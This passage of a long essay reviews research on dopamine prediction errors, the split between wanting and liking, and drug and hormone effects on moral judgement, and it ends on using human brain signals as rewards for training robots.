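In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of dopamine neurons in macaques closely matched this formula. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons they recorded fired faster after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. The same neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they slowed down when an expected reward failed to come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that if a juice reward comes late, firing dips at the usual time and rises when the juice arrives.

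Later experiments tested whether these bursts cause learning. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment in rats and used light to activate the animals' dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the second cue, which blocking would normally have prevented.

Dudhabhate and Costa describe the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list results that the formula does not explain. Some dopamine neurons respond when a reward is as large as expected but of a different kind. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. Dopamine release also tracked errors in predicting these cues. Greenstreet,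 Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that some dopamine signals concern which action the animal takes. If these results hold up, a burst of dopamine may show only that something unexpected happened, not that it was good.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the standard account of learning. In the experiment, thirsty mice learned that a tone came before sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600. Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, whereas standard models predict that the first group should learn more in an hour because it gets many more trials. The mice with short waits began to lick in anticipation after 94 trials on average, and those with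 long waits after 9. Their dopamine responses to the tone emerged after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively.

Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it, so the brain works backwards from rewards instead of forwards from cues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, also from 2026, defends a model of this type against an experiment that seemed to favour forward prediction. The dispute is unresolved, and Dudhabhate and Costa expect the standard theory to be greatly improved or abandoned.

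### Why expected goods almost disappear

If the standard theory is even roughly right, the size of a dopamine signal doesn't measure how much a person values something. Suppose a man's wife comes home every evening at six, which is worth 100 to him, and one day he unexpectedly finds a coin worth 1. Because he expects her, her arrival produces an error of 100 − 100 = 0, while the coin produces an error of 1. Anyone who ranked his values by his dopamine would put the coin above his wife. The signal would reflect her importance only if she failed to come home one evening, which would produce an error of −100.

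The signal can also have the wrong sign. An employee who expects a £3,000 rise and gets £2,000 is better off than before, but the news produces a negative prediction error.

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by controlling what people expect. In the juice example, the burst at the light reflects the value of what is coming. The full history of errors also reveals the juice's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the errors at the time of the juice are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, which add up to 100. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 10, the value of the juice, even though the latest burst is close to zero. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's view that reward signals are evidence to interpret, since understanding each signal requires knowing what the person expected at the time.

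However, the calculation requires knowing the learning rate. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, two groups of mice heard the same tone and drank the same sugar water, but one group learned ten times as much per trial as the other. Someone who assumed the same learning rate for both groups would get the values badly wrong.

### Wanting and liking

The *r* in the formula is whatever the brain treats as reward, and the formula does not require it to feel good. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes liking from wanting, which usually occur together. Liking is the pleasure of having a reward. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull towards a reward or something that signals it. Unlike wanting to finish a degree, it need not involve any plan or belief that the thing is good.

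Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats do much the same, so researchers can use their faces to study pleasure. Berridge initially expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but they did not. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) also describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's main reward areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet when researchers squirted a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of pleasure. After training gave them an aversion to the taste, they gaped at it, so their earlier reaction was not a fixed reflex.

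According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and eat more, but do not show more liking. Pleased facial expressions do increase when opioids and certain other chemicals stimulate small areas of the brain called hedonic hotspots.

Rats can't report whether they enjoyed sugar, so treating their facial expressions as a sign of pleasure is another reverse inference. Evidence from people makes this inference more convincing. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients rated sugar and milkshakes as highly as people without the disease did, even when the patients were apathetic about getting such things.

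People can also pursue something without knowing it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons gave a placebo and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices showed a preference that a questionnaire would have missed.

The most extreme separation comes from rats that seek out pain. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, used light to activate neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Ordinary rats touched the rod once or twice a session, then kicked bedding over it or stayed away. Rats in the two groups that responded to the stimulation took about 14 shocks a session. They also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod about ten times in twenty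 minutes. When the light was off, most of the attraction disappeared.

The researchers found good evidence against the idea that the rats accepted the shocks because the stimulation felt good. When the rats could earn the stimulation without shocks, about 40% showed no interest, yet these rats had touched the rod almost as often as the others. However, only 11 rats were uninterested, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

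### A craving that comes before the taste

Wanting usually follows past enjoyment, as when someone returns to a restaurant she liked. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, tested whether wanting requires past enjoyment. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the addiction review.) They trained twelve rats to expect a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

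After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that make the body behave as if it is short of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day the lever came out again, but no salty water followed. The rats went straight to the lever, sniffed it and nibbled it. They were no more attracted than before to a lever that predicted sugar, or to one that predicted nothing. They tasted the salt again only after this test, and then showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. Once their salt levels had recovered, they lost much of their interest in the lever.

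In the standard theory, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted the salt in their new state and found it pleasant. Berridge and his colleagues therefore add a term for the state of the body, *κ*:

value of cue = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*(next)

In the rat's normal state, *κ* is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose this value is −3 and nothing further follows the cue. If salt deprivation raises *κ* to about 150, which has a natural logarithm of about 5, the cue's value becomes −3 + 5 = 2 without any new learning.

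This is a serious problem for inferring values from a history of reward signals. Until the rats rushed to the lever, all their experience with it had given them reason to avoid it. A researcher who knew that history but not the state of their bodies would have predicted the wrong choice.

The experiment is less informative about dopamine. Cells in the brain's dopamine areas were more active in salt-deprived rats that saw the lever, but this does not show that dopamine caused the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the brain's main reward areas, did not change rats' appetite for salt. Wanting and liking also reversed together in the lever experiment, so it is not a case of wanting without liking. The new desire served the rats' welfare because they needed salt, whereas the attraction to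 the shock rod looked much the same from outside but only harmed the animal.

### Blocking dopamine and opioids in people

If people's brains work like rats' brains, a drug that blocks dopamine should reduce wanting, and one that blocks opioids should reduce liking. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The rewards were chocolate milk and gentle strokes on the forearm. Participants squeezed a handgrip to improve their chances of getting the better milk or the nicer stroke, and sensors on their faces recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

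| | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort for milk (80% of maximum on placebo)** | Fell to 75% | Fell to 74% |
| **Effort for strokes** | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Smiling more at rewards they liked more** | Mostly remained | Reversed |
| **Ratings of wanting and liking** | No clear change | No clear change |

The pattern partly matches the research on rats. Blocking dopamine reduced effort for food and had little effect on smiles, while blocking opioids affected both. The result for smiling was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), but a separate analysis supported it.

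The last row is harder to interpret. If ratings are the right measure of liking, neither drug changed how much people liked anything, but if facial expressions are, the opioid blocker probably did. This is the calibration problem again, and here the volunteers' own reports conflict with the theory.

Results from other studies are also mixed. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports no significant effect of the same dopamine blocker on wanting, or of the opioid blocker on liking, though the groups may have differed before they took the drugs. In *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, both drugs weakened people's responses to cues for reward, so opioids seem to contribute to wanting as well as to liking. A pill that partly blocks receptors all over the brain is much less precise than the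 methods available in rats, and may be too imprecise to separate wanting from liking cleanly. The human results give little support to the idea that dopamine produces pleasure, but they do not yet establish the clear division between wanting and liking that Berridge found in animals.

### Pressing for stimulation

Much of dopamine's reputation as a pleasure chemical goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send a current into their own brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some went hungry because they kept pressing during the only time food was available. Many scientists concluded that the electrodes had reached the brain's pleasure centres.

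Pressing a lever shows that the rat prefers the stimulation to going without it, but not that the rat enjoys it. Korb and colleagues cite an experiment in which releasing dopamine by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more but did not increase their facial expressions of pleasure. A rat that starves beside its food is also badly off, regardless of how the stimulation feels. Rats probably neither endorse nor reject their desires, since there is little reason to think that they reflect on them.

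People do reflect on their desires, and a few have had similar electrodes implanted. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient known as B-19, who pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected it. Heath reported that the patient felt euphoria. Berridge has argued that the stimulation may have sexually aroused him and made him want more of it without giving him much pleasure. The case is poor evidence for either view. Heath was using the electrodes to try to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual, so he had a stake in describing their effects as pleasurable. The protests show that B-19 wanted the stimulation during the session, but perhaps not whether he would have endorsed that desire a week later.

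In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She began stimulating herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

Turning the dial and begging were both choices, so her preferences changed from one hour to the next. Her welfare is easier to judge, because she was harming her body and losing touch with the people around her, whatever pleasure she got. Her pleas are the best evidence of what she endorsed, like the smoker's morning requests that nobody offer her a cigarette. They count for more than her demands for the device because she made them despite the craving and stood to gain only control over it. A recording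 of activity in her reward circuits might have predicted when she would reach for the dial, but researchers would still have needed her pleas to learn that she wished she wouldn't.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it by acting directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take the second kind, called dopamine agonists, begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Robinson and Berridge point out in their review of addiction that people with Parkinson's who take no medication are less likely than other people to have such problems.

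The largest survey of these problems interviewed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. MDedge, a medical news service, reported these early results from a conference:

| Current problem | Patients on dopamine agonists | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Any of the four below** | 17% | 7% |
| **Compulsive buying** | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| **Binge eating** | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| **Compulsive sexual behaviour** | 4.4% | 1.7% |
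| **Pathological gambling** | 3.5% | 1.6% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would cause pathological gambling in about 2 of every 100 patients who take them, and at least one of the four problems in about 10. The survey cannot establish this, because doctors chose who got which drug and may have given agonists more often to patients already at higher risk. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the clinics selected patients at random, which makes the rates more trustworthy, and that a manufacturer supported the study.

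Other estimates are higher. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients had at least one such behaviour, but that figure includes hobbies pursued to excess and taking too much medication. Only 4.2% gambled pathologically. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* cites a study in which more than half of the patients on agonists had problems at some point within five years.

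Dopamine appears to affect what patients who take the drug levodopa want much more than what they enjoy. The brain converts levodopa into dopamine, and some patients take far more than the prescribed dose. Robinson and Berridge cite research in which the amount of dopamine that levodopa released in such patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

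Suppose a retired accountant who has never gambled starts taking a dopamine agonist and loses half his savings on betting sites. Judging by his choices, he prefers betting to keeping the money. He bets deliberately, planning his evenings around it and finding clever ways to borrow. Robinson and Berridge call this kind of desire a motivational compulsion. It changes what people choose rather than forcing them to act against their choices. A good enough reason can still override it, so he might not bet while his wife is in the room.

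The drug has mixed effects on his welfare. He loses his savings, but the drug may also let him button his shirt and walk to the shops. He may be worse off overall even if he enjoys every bet, and if he no longer enjoys them, he gets nothing in return for the money he loses.

His dopamine does not reveal whether he endorses the gambling. If he hands his bank cards to his daughter and asks her not to give them back, he has disowned it. If he says he has finally learned to have fun, he may mean it, or the drug may have affected his judgement as well as his desires. His doctor could lower the dose and ask him again. In the European survey, most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them, so he might well lose the urge. If he then looked back on the betting with horror, that would be strong evidence that he had never endorsed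 it, though without the urge he may also find it hard to remember why it appealed to him.

Patients tend to under-report these problems, and their silence is harder to interpret. They may be ashamed, which would suggest that they do not endorse what they are doing. But a patient might equally keep quiet because he sees nothing wrong with his gambling, or because he fears that the doctor will take away a drug that lets him move.

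People do not always regret what the drugs lead them to do. Another patient on the same agonist might start painting for ten hours a day and be glad of it both on the drug and off it. Her urge to paint could be as strong as the accountant's urge to bet, and could produce the same dopamine response, even though she endorses what she is doing and he may not. Finding out whether they endorse it requires asking them both, preferably more than once.

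## Whose values are measured when a hormone or drug changes moral judgement

Parkinson's drugs can change what patients want, and experiments on healthy volunteers suggest that changing body chemistry can also change what people judge to be right. If a woman approves of an act on Monday and condemns it on Tuesday after taking a pill, a blood test could show that she had taken the pill, but not which judgement was really hers.

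### Serotonin and harm

Citalopram is an antidepressant that stops nerve cells from reabsorbing serotonin, which raises serotonin activity. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues tested whether citalopram affects moral judgement. Each volunteer judged dilemmas like the runaway trolley on citalopram, on atomoxetine (which acts on noradrenaline instead) and on a placebo, without knowing which they had taken.

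*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram made people less willing to endorse harming one person to save many. The effect appeared only in cases like the footbridge dilemma, where someone has to do the harm in a direct and upsetting way. Nearly all of it came from people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

These dilemmas were imaginary, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real money and real electric shocks. Each participant made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The participant always got the money, but half the time a stranger in another room would get the shocks. A computer picked one choice to carry out at the end. The researchers modelled each choice as a trade-off:

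value of accepting = (1 − *κ*) × extra money − *κ* × extra shocks

The model also allows for people caring more about losses than gains. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a *κ* near 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent one shock. Without the adjustment for losses, a person is indifferent when the money per shock equals *κ* ÷ (1 − *κ*).

In one experiment, 43 people took 30 milligrams of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. The drug raised the average price of a shock by about 70%:

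| Who gets the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| **The participant** | 35p | 60p |
| **A stranger** | 44p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug probably made people more reluctant to accept pain for money in general, since it raised the price they put on their own pain just as much as the price they put on the stranger's. Someone who saw only the choices about strangers might conclude instead that it makes people kinder.

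The other experiment tested levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. People on placebo wanted about 10p more to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. A dose of 150 milligrams shrank this gap, and the 43 people who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than the 43 on placebo. The evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.04), and a direct test found no significant difference between the effects of levodopa and citalopram on the gap (p = 0.15).

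The 2015 result for citalopram supports the 2010 one, since participants given the drug were more reluctant to cause harm in both studies. But the studies used different tasks and Crockett led both, so the 2015 study is not an independent replication.

### Testosterone and moral rules

Someone who refuses to push a stranger off a footbridge may be following a rule against killing, or may just be reluctant to act. Brannon, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *Exogenous testosterone increases sensitivity to moral norms in moral dilemma judgements*, separated these explanations by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action instead of forbidding it. The benefits of acting also exceed the costs in some dilemmas and fall short of them in others. Three simple kinds of people would respond as follows:

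| | Rule forbids acting, benefits larger | Rule forbids acting, costs larger | Rule requires acting, benefits larger | Rule requires acting, costs larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows consequences** | Acts | Does not act | Acts | Does not act |
| **Follows rules** | Does not act | Does not act | Acts | Acts |
| **Avoids acting** | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act |

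The footbridge dilemma belongs in the first column, where someone who follows rules and someone who avoids acting give the same answer. Researchers can tell the two apart only by also using the other columns. The CNI model does this to estimate how much consequences, norms and a preference for inaction each contribute to a person's answers.

Brannon and colleagues gave 100 students testosterone through the nose and 100 a placebo. Freitas and Osório's (2022) review of 20 studies, *Moral judgment and hormones*, lists the dose as 14 milligrams. Testosterone made people follow moral rules more closely, contrary to the researchers' predictions. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations, which means there is about a 63% chance that a random person from the testosterone group would follow moral rules more closely than a random person from the placebo group.

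However, students with high natural testosterone before the dose followed rules less closely than those with low levels, by a similar amount (0.44). *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, suggests that some other trait, such as psychopathy, is linked to both high testosterone and weak concern for rules. If so, a high reading is a sign that someone cares less about rules, even though giving the same person more testosterone would make them care more.

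Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly, and related trials have had mixed results. Arnocky, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Exogenous Testosterone on Men's Moral Decision-Making*, gave 30 men 150 milligrams of testosterone as a skin gel, which had no significant overall effect. Freitas and Osório describe two trials in which 20 women took half a milligram under the tongue. One found more consequentialist judgements in a single type of dilemma, and the other found no overall effect.

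The largest trial measured behaviour such as generosity and fairness rather than responses to moral dilemmas. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 500 men 11 milligrams of testosterone and 500 a placebo, and found no support for any of their nine main hypotheses. When the men could share $10 with another person, those on testosterone gave about 4 cents less, a difference easily explained by chance. The trial would probably have detected an effect half as large as the one on moral rules. Earlier studies that reported effects on such behaviour had between 24 and 118 participants, so many of their findings may have been flukes.

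*Testosterone Administration Induces a Red Shift in Democrats* (Alogaily, Zahedzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 136 men, testosterone made weakly committed Democrats feel 45% warmer towards Republican presidential candidates but did not affect strongly committed Democrats or Republicans. The same caution applies here, because an effect in one subgroup of a small sample needs a larger study to confirm it.

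### Stress and moral choice

Stress is a cruder intervention than a drug, because it changes cortisol, heart rate, mood and attention all at once. Researchers usually put people through the Trier test, with its speech and mental arithmetic, and then give them moral dilemmas. Freitas and Osório review five papers that did this and measured cortisol, by teams led by Starcke, Youssef and Singer:

| Experiment | Participants | What went with higher cortisol | Correlation |
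|---|---|---|---|
| **Starcke, 2011** | 40 | Fewer altruistic choices in highly emotional dilemmas, among stressed people | −0.56 |
| **Youssef, 2012** | 65 | Fewer consequentialist choices in personal dilemmas | −0.27 |
| **Singer, 2017** | 50 men | More altruistic choices | 0.35 |
| **Singer, 2020** | 40 men | Nothing significant | 0.23 at most |
| **Singer, 2021, first study** | 99 | Nothing significant | 0.16 at most, in either direction |
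| **Singer, 2021, second study** | 80 | More altruistic choices, among stressed women | 0.34 |

Starcke's and Singer's experiments both used everyday dilemmas about altruism but found significant effects in opposite directions. Youssef's result has more support. In that experiment, the 33 stressed people were less willing than the other 32 to sacrifice one person to save many. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes a later experiment by Li and colleagues in which stress also made people follow moral rules more closely and prefer inaction.

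The effect of stress on honesty may depend on how honest someone already is. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) stressed people and gave them a chance to cheat, seemingly undetected. Stress made relatively honest people more honest and relatively dishonest people less honest. If this holds up, knowing only that a person was stressed would not be enough to predict whether they would become more or less honest.

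Chronic stress seems to matter less. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, found that students who reported more chronic stress made more deontological choices. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reanalysed the data from those 197 students. The link disappeared when they used full scores instead of reducing stress to high or low and answers to yes or no. They also found no link in 208 new participants.

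### One person, two judgements

The evidence is best for citalopram, and it is enough to raise a problem. Suppose Ines, like the average participant in the experiment, would have to be paid 44p per shock to hurt a stranger on an ordinary day and 73p on citalopram. If offered 60p, she would accept without the drug and refuse with it. She may not notice that anything has changed, since the participants could not tell whether they had taken the drug. A blood test could detect the drug, but accepting and refusing would both be her own deliberate choices.

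Many preferences depend on the state of the body, and nobody needs to ask which is the real one. Ines wants water when she is thirsty and not after she has drunk a litre. Hurting a stranger is different because the shock is just as painful for him whether or not she has taken a drug. If she thinks there is one right answer about whether to shock him for 60p, she must think that one of her choices, with the drug or without it, is a mistake.

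### Trusting the normal state

One response is to trust the judgement a person makes in their normal or healthy state. This works well for someone who is drunk or has a high fever. But people distrust drunken judgements because they know drunk people overlook things that matter, such as how fast a car is going, and they would distrust a sober person who overlooked the same things.

People in normal states also differ in their moral judgements. Brannon's students with high and low natural testosterone were presumably healthy, yet they differed in how closely they followed moral rules. If "normal" means what is usual for a person, then a woman who has taken citalopram for ten years is in her normal state when she refuses the 60p. Her doctor might also call that state the healthy one, because the drug lifted her depression. Ines has never been depressed, so her healthy state is the one in which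 she accepts. We therefore can't decide which woman is right about the stranger by asking which state is healthy.

Knowing whether citalopram improves people's moral judgement might help, but that is also a moral question. The bioethicists John Harris and Sarah Chan argued that greater reluctance to harm others could make people behave worse. Their example was Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on human enhancement, replies that the evidence concerned harm to innocent people in dilemmas with no agreed answer, whereas virtually everyone agrees that Schuringa did the right thing. The other passengers were afraid, but they did not think stopping the terrorist would be wrong.

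This is a good reply, but it does not settle the footbridge case. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push the stranger will say that citalopram improves judgement there, and someone who thinks it is right will say that the drug makes judgement worse, even if they agree completely about what it does to serotonin.

### Averaging over states

Another response is to treat Ines's judgements as repeated measurements and average them. If she is slightly harsher after sleeping badly and slightly softer after a good lunch, an average over many days should be a better guide than any single day. This assumes that the variations are random errors around her true view. A drug shifts all the judgements she makes while taking it in the same direction, so averaging them with her other judgements helps only if her true view lies between the two.

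The result also depends on how much weight each state gets. With equal weights, the average of 44p and 73p is 58.5p, so Ines should accept the offer of 60p. If she takes citalopram on 300 days of the year and each day counts equally, her average is

(65 × 44p + 300 × 73p) ÷ 365 ≈ 68p

and she should refuse. Counting each day equally may seem fair, but it would allow someone to change her true values by secretly drugging her for long enough. The obvious way to prevent this is to leave out the days when she was drugged against her will, but that means deciding which states count before taking the average.

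### Asking which state she endorses

A better response is to ask Ines. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. One drug addict may hate his craving and want not to act on it, while another is glad of his and would want it back if it faded. Their cravings could be equally strong, but only the second addict identifies with his. Similarly, Ines could consider both of her choices about the stranger and say which one she wants to act on.

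This can sometimes settle the matter. If she stands by refusing both on and off citalopram, she endorses refusing, even though she would accept the money on an ordinary day. By the same test, the Parkinson's patient who is glad of her painting both on and off her medication endorses painting.

But Ines also has to reflect in some bodily state, and the drug could affect her reflection as much as her choice. She might think her ordinary self is callous while she is on citalopram, and that her medicated self is timid once she is off it. She would then endorse whichever judgement she made in her current state. If she were asked which of these endorsements she endorses, her answer could again depend on whether she was on the drug. The philosopher Gary Watson made a related objection to Frankfurt in 1975. He argued that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so we need some further reason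 to treat it as the person's own view.

Ines could reflect on both choices for several weeks, on and off the drug, knowing what the shocks feel like. If she kept reaching the same conclusion, it would be reasonable to call it hers. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good reflection, for example whether to discount what she thinks when she is frightened or needs the money. A hormone test could help show that she was frightened, but not whether fear was making her judgement worse or helping her notice something she had missed.

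### Wentworth and companionate love

Unlike Ines, who can compare her two states, John Wentworth believes he has only ever been in one of his. In *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* (2025), he says that his oxytocin receptors probably do not work normally and that he does not feel companionate love, a sense of deep loving connection. He would view a button that gave him normal receptors much as he views a syringe of heroin. It might be interesting to try, but he expects it would give him a powerful new thing to pursue and harm his existing values.

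He thinks oxytocin is especially dangerous because it tends to be the strongest single contributor to a person's values, and because loving companionship is fairly easy for most people to get, at least compared with building a company or advancing a field of research. Someone who can be happy that easily has less reason to attempt anything harder. He also sees men who are happy in relationships that look bad to him, and he considers his own ten-year relationship bad overall, even though he thinks it was better than most of theirs. He does not want other people to turn off their oxytocin, because he thinks losing it would leave them depressed, whereas he never had it.

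Prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still form pair bonds, so faulty receptors may not explain why Wentworth does not feel this kind of love. But his argument would be much the same if the cause were something else.

Several readers thought Wentworth exaggerated the danger. One described companionate love as a mild, pleasant warmth that most adults manage as well as their other emotions. People who ruin their lives for love are easy to notice, and they are often also driven by sexual desire, infatuation or loneliness. Someone who had never felt anger might be just as relieved after seeing what angry people do. Another reader knew many people who care a lot about their relationships and are still very ambitious. These replies weaken the comparison with heroin considerably, although Wentworth could still be right that love would make him less ambitious.

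Another reader argued that functioning oxytocin receptors would probably be good for Wentworth because the rest of his brain evolved to work with them. The reader conceded that Wentworth's goals differ from what evolution selects for. A body that works as it evolved to may be better at raising children, but that gives him little reason to press the button if he would rather do research.

The best reply is that Wentworth may be missing evidence. One reader imagined a magic pill that other people are glad they took, though nobody can say what it does. One could reasonably refuse the pill out of caution, but not insist that taking it would go against one's values. Wentworth knows roughly what heroin does, but he has never felt companionate love, so he cannot be sure that he doesn't value it. The same reader asked whether a man who has his first orgasm at 40 has acquired a new value or discovered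 that an old one had gone unmet for decades. Another reader compared getting working receptors to clearing a blocked nose and finding that food tastes good after all.

This should worry Wentworth, because on his own account reward signals are people's evidence about their values. Someone who lacks one kind of signal could be wrong about what he values, as someone with a blocked nose could be wrong about how food tastes. Wentworth could answer that food has a flavour whether or not anyone can smell it, whereas his values are only whatever makes sense of the signals he actually gets. If none of those signals has ever responded to loving connection, he may have no hidden value for it, in which case the button would create one. A test could confirm that his receptors are faulty, but it would not show whether he already has that value.

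Asking what Wentworth endorses does not settle the question either. He endorses life without companionate love, while most people who feel that love would endorse keeping it. One reader suggested that people build the values they endorse out of their more immediate urges. People who get pleasure from closeness often come to endorse close relationships as a goal, but someone who gets none will not. If so, Wentworth's considered refusal is sincere but partly a product of the missing signal.

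He would learn more from a button whose effects wore off after a month. He could first write down what he cares about, spend the month with working receptors, and look back once they had stopped working again. If he was still glad to be without love, his refusal would carry more weight than it does now. If he missed it, he would have to work out whether he had found something good or was like a heroin user in withdrawal. Checking whether he had neglected everything on his list that month would help.

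## What happens when bodily signals are used to train machines

Wentworth can feel drawn to something and still ask whether to pursue it, but a machine that learns from bodily signals has no such check unless its designers add one. Training makes it repeat whatever raised its reward. Researchers have used brain waves, pulse and eye movements as rewards, and simulated robots and cars have often learned faster as a result. But these signals mostly show that a person noticed a mistake, felt alarmed or paid attention. They also become much less reliable once a machine can change them without doing its job better.

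### From a brain wave to a reward

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, which works badly when rewards are rare. If a robot arm earns reward only for putting a can in the right place, it may never do so by chance, and then it learns nothing. Engineers can add rewards for partial progress, but they have to design new ones for each task, which takes a lot of work. A person watching the arm often sees at once that it has gone wrong, and her brain then produces an error-related potential, a brain wave that electrodes on the scalp can record.

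Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turn this wave into a reward in four steps:

1. Electrodes record the brain's electrical activity. The researchers filter out very slow and very fast fluctuations and cut the recording into two-second pieces, each lined up with the moment when the person sees what the robot has done.
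2. A classifier estimates the probability, *p*, that a piece contains an error-related potential. It has learned from earlier pieces with labels showing whether the robot really made a mistake.
3. A formula turns *p* into a number that is higher when a mistake seems less likely.
4. The program multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the reward for the task.

A second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, uses this formula:

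total reward = task reward + weight × (0.5 − *p*)

With a weight of 0.3, a movement that gives *p* = 0.9 lowers the robot's reward by 0.12, and one that gives *p* = 0.2 raises it by 0.09. When the classifier is completely uncertain (*p* = 0.5), the reward does not change. The first study uses 1 − *p* instead, which adds a constant amount at every step. This makes no difference if every attempt lasts equally long, but it would increase the incentive to take longer if the robot could decide when to finish.

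### Why a noisy signal can be enough

In 2017, a research group in Bremen used error-related potentials as a robot's only reward. People made hand gestures to send the robot left, right or forward, and the robot started out not knowing what any gesture meant. After each action, the robot received a reward of 1 if a classifier detected no error-related potential and 0 if it detected one. Seven people trained a simulated robot and seven trained a real one, and the real robot learned the gestures correctly. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over errors and correct actions, was about 90%.

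Even at that accuracy, many alarms are false. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of errors and wrongly reports an error after 10% of correct actions. If the robot errs 11% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

0.11 × 0.90 ÷ (0.11 × 0.90 + 0.89 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

When the classifier is right 90% of the time and the robot errs only 1% of the time, just 8% of alarms are real. But the robot can still learn by averaging over many tries, because a correct action receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, however rare mistakes become. If the classifier is right only 70% of the time, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and after 25 tries of each action, the correct one would still be ahead more than 99% of the time.

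However, repetition does not correct consistent errors. If a person always sees a certain correct movement as a mistake, the robot will learn to avoid that movement.

### Robot arms in 2025

The two 2025 studies set harder tasks. Both trained a simulated robot arm using public recordings of twelve people watching a real robot. In the first study, the arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The classifier for each person was trained on the other eleven, and its accuracy was usually between 70 and 90%.

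| What earned reward | Success in the middle third of training | Success in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| **Finishing the task without collisions** | 1% | 0% |
| **The same, plus brain signals** | 17% | 39% |
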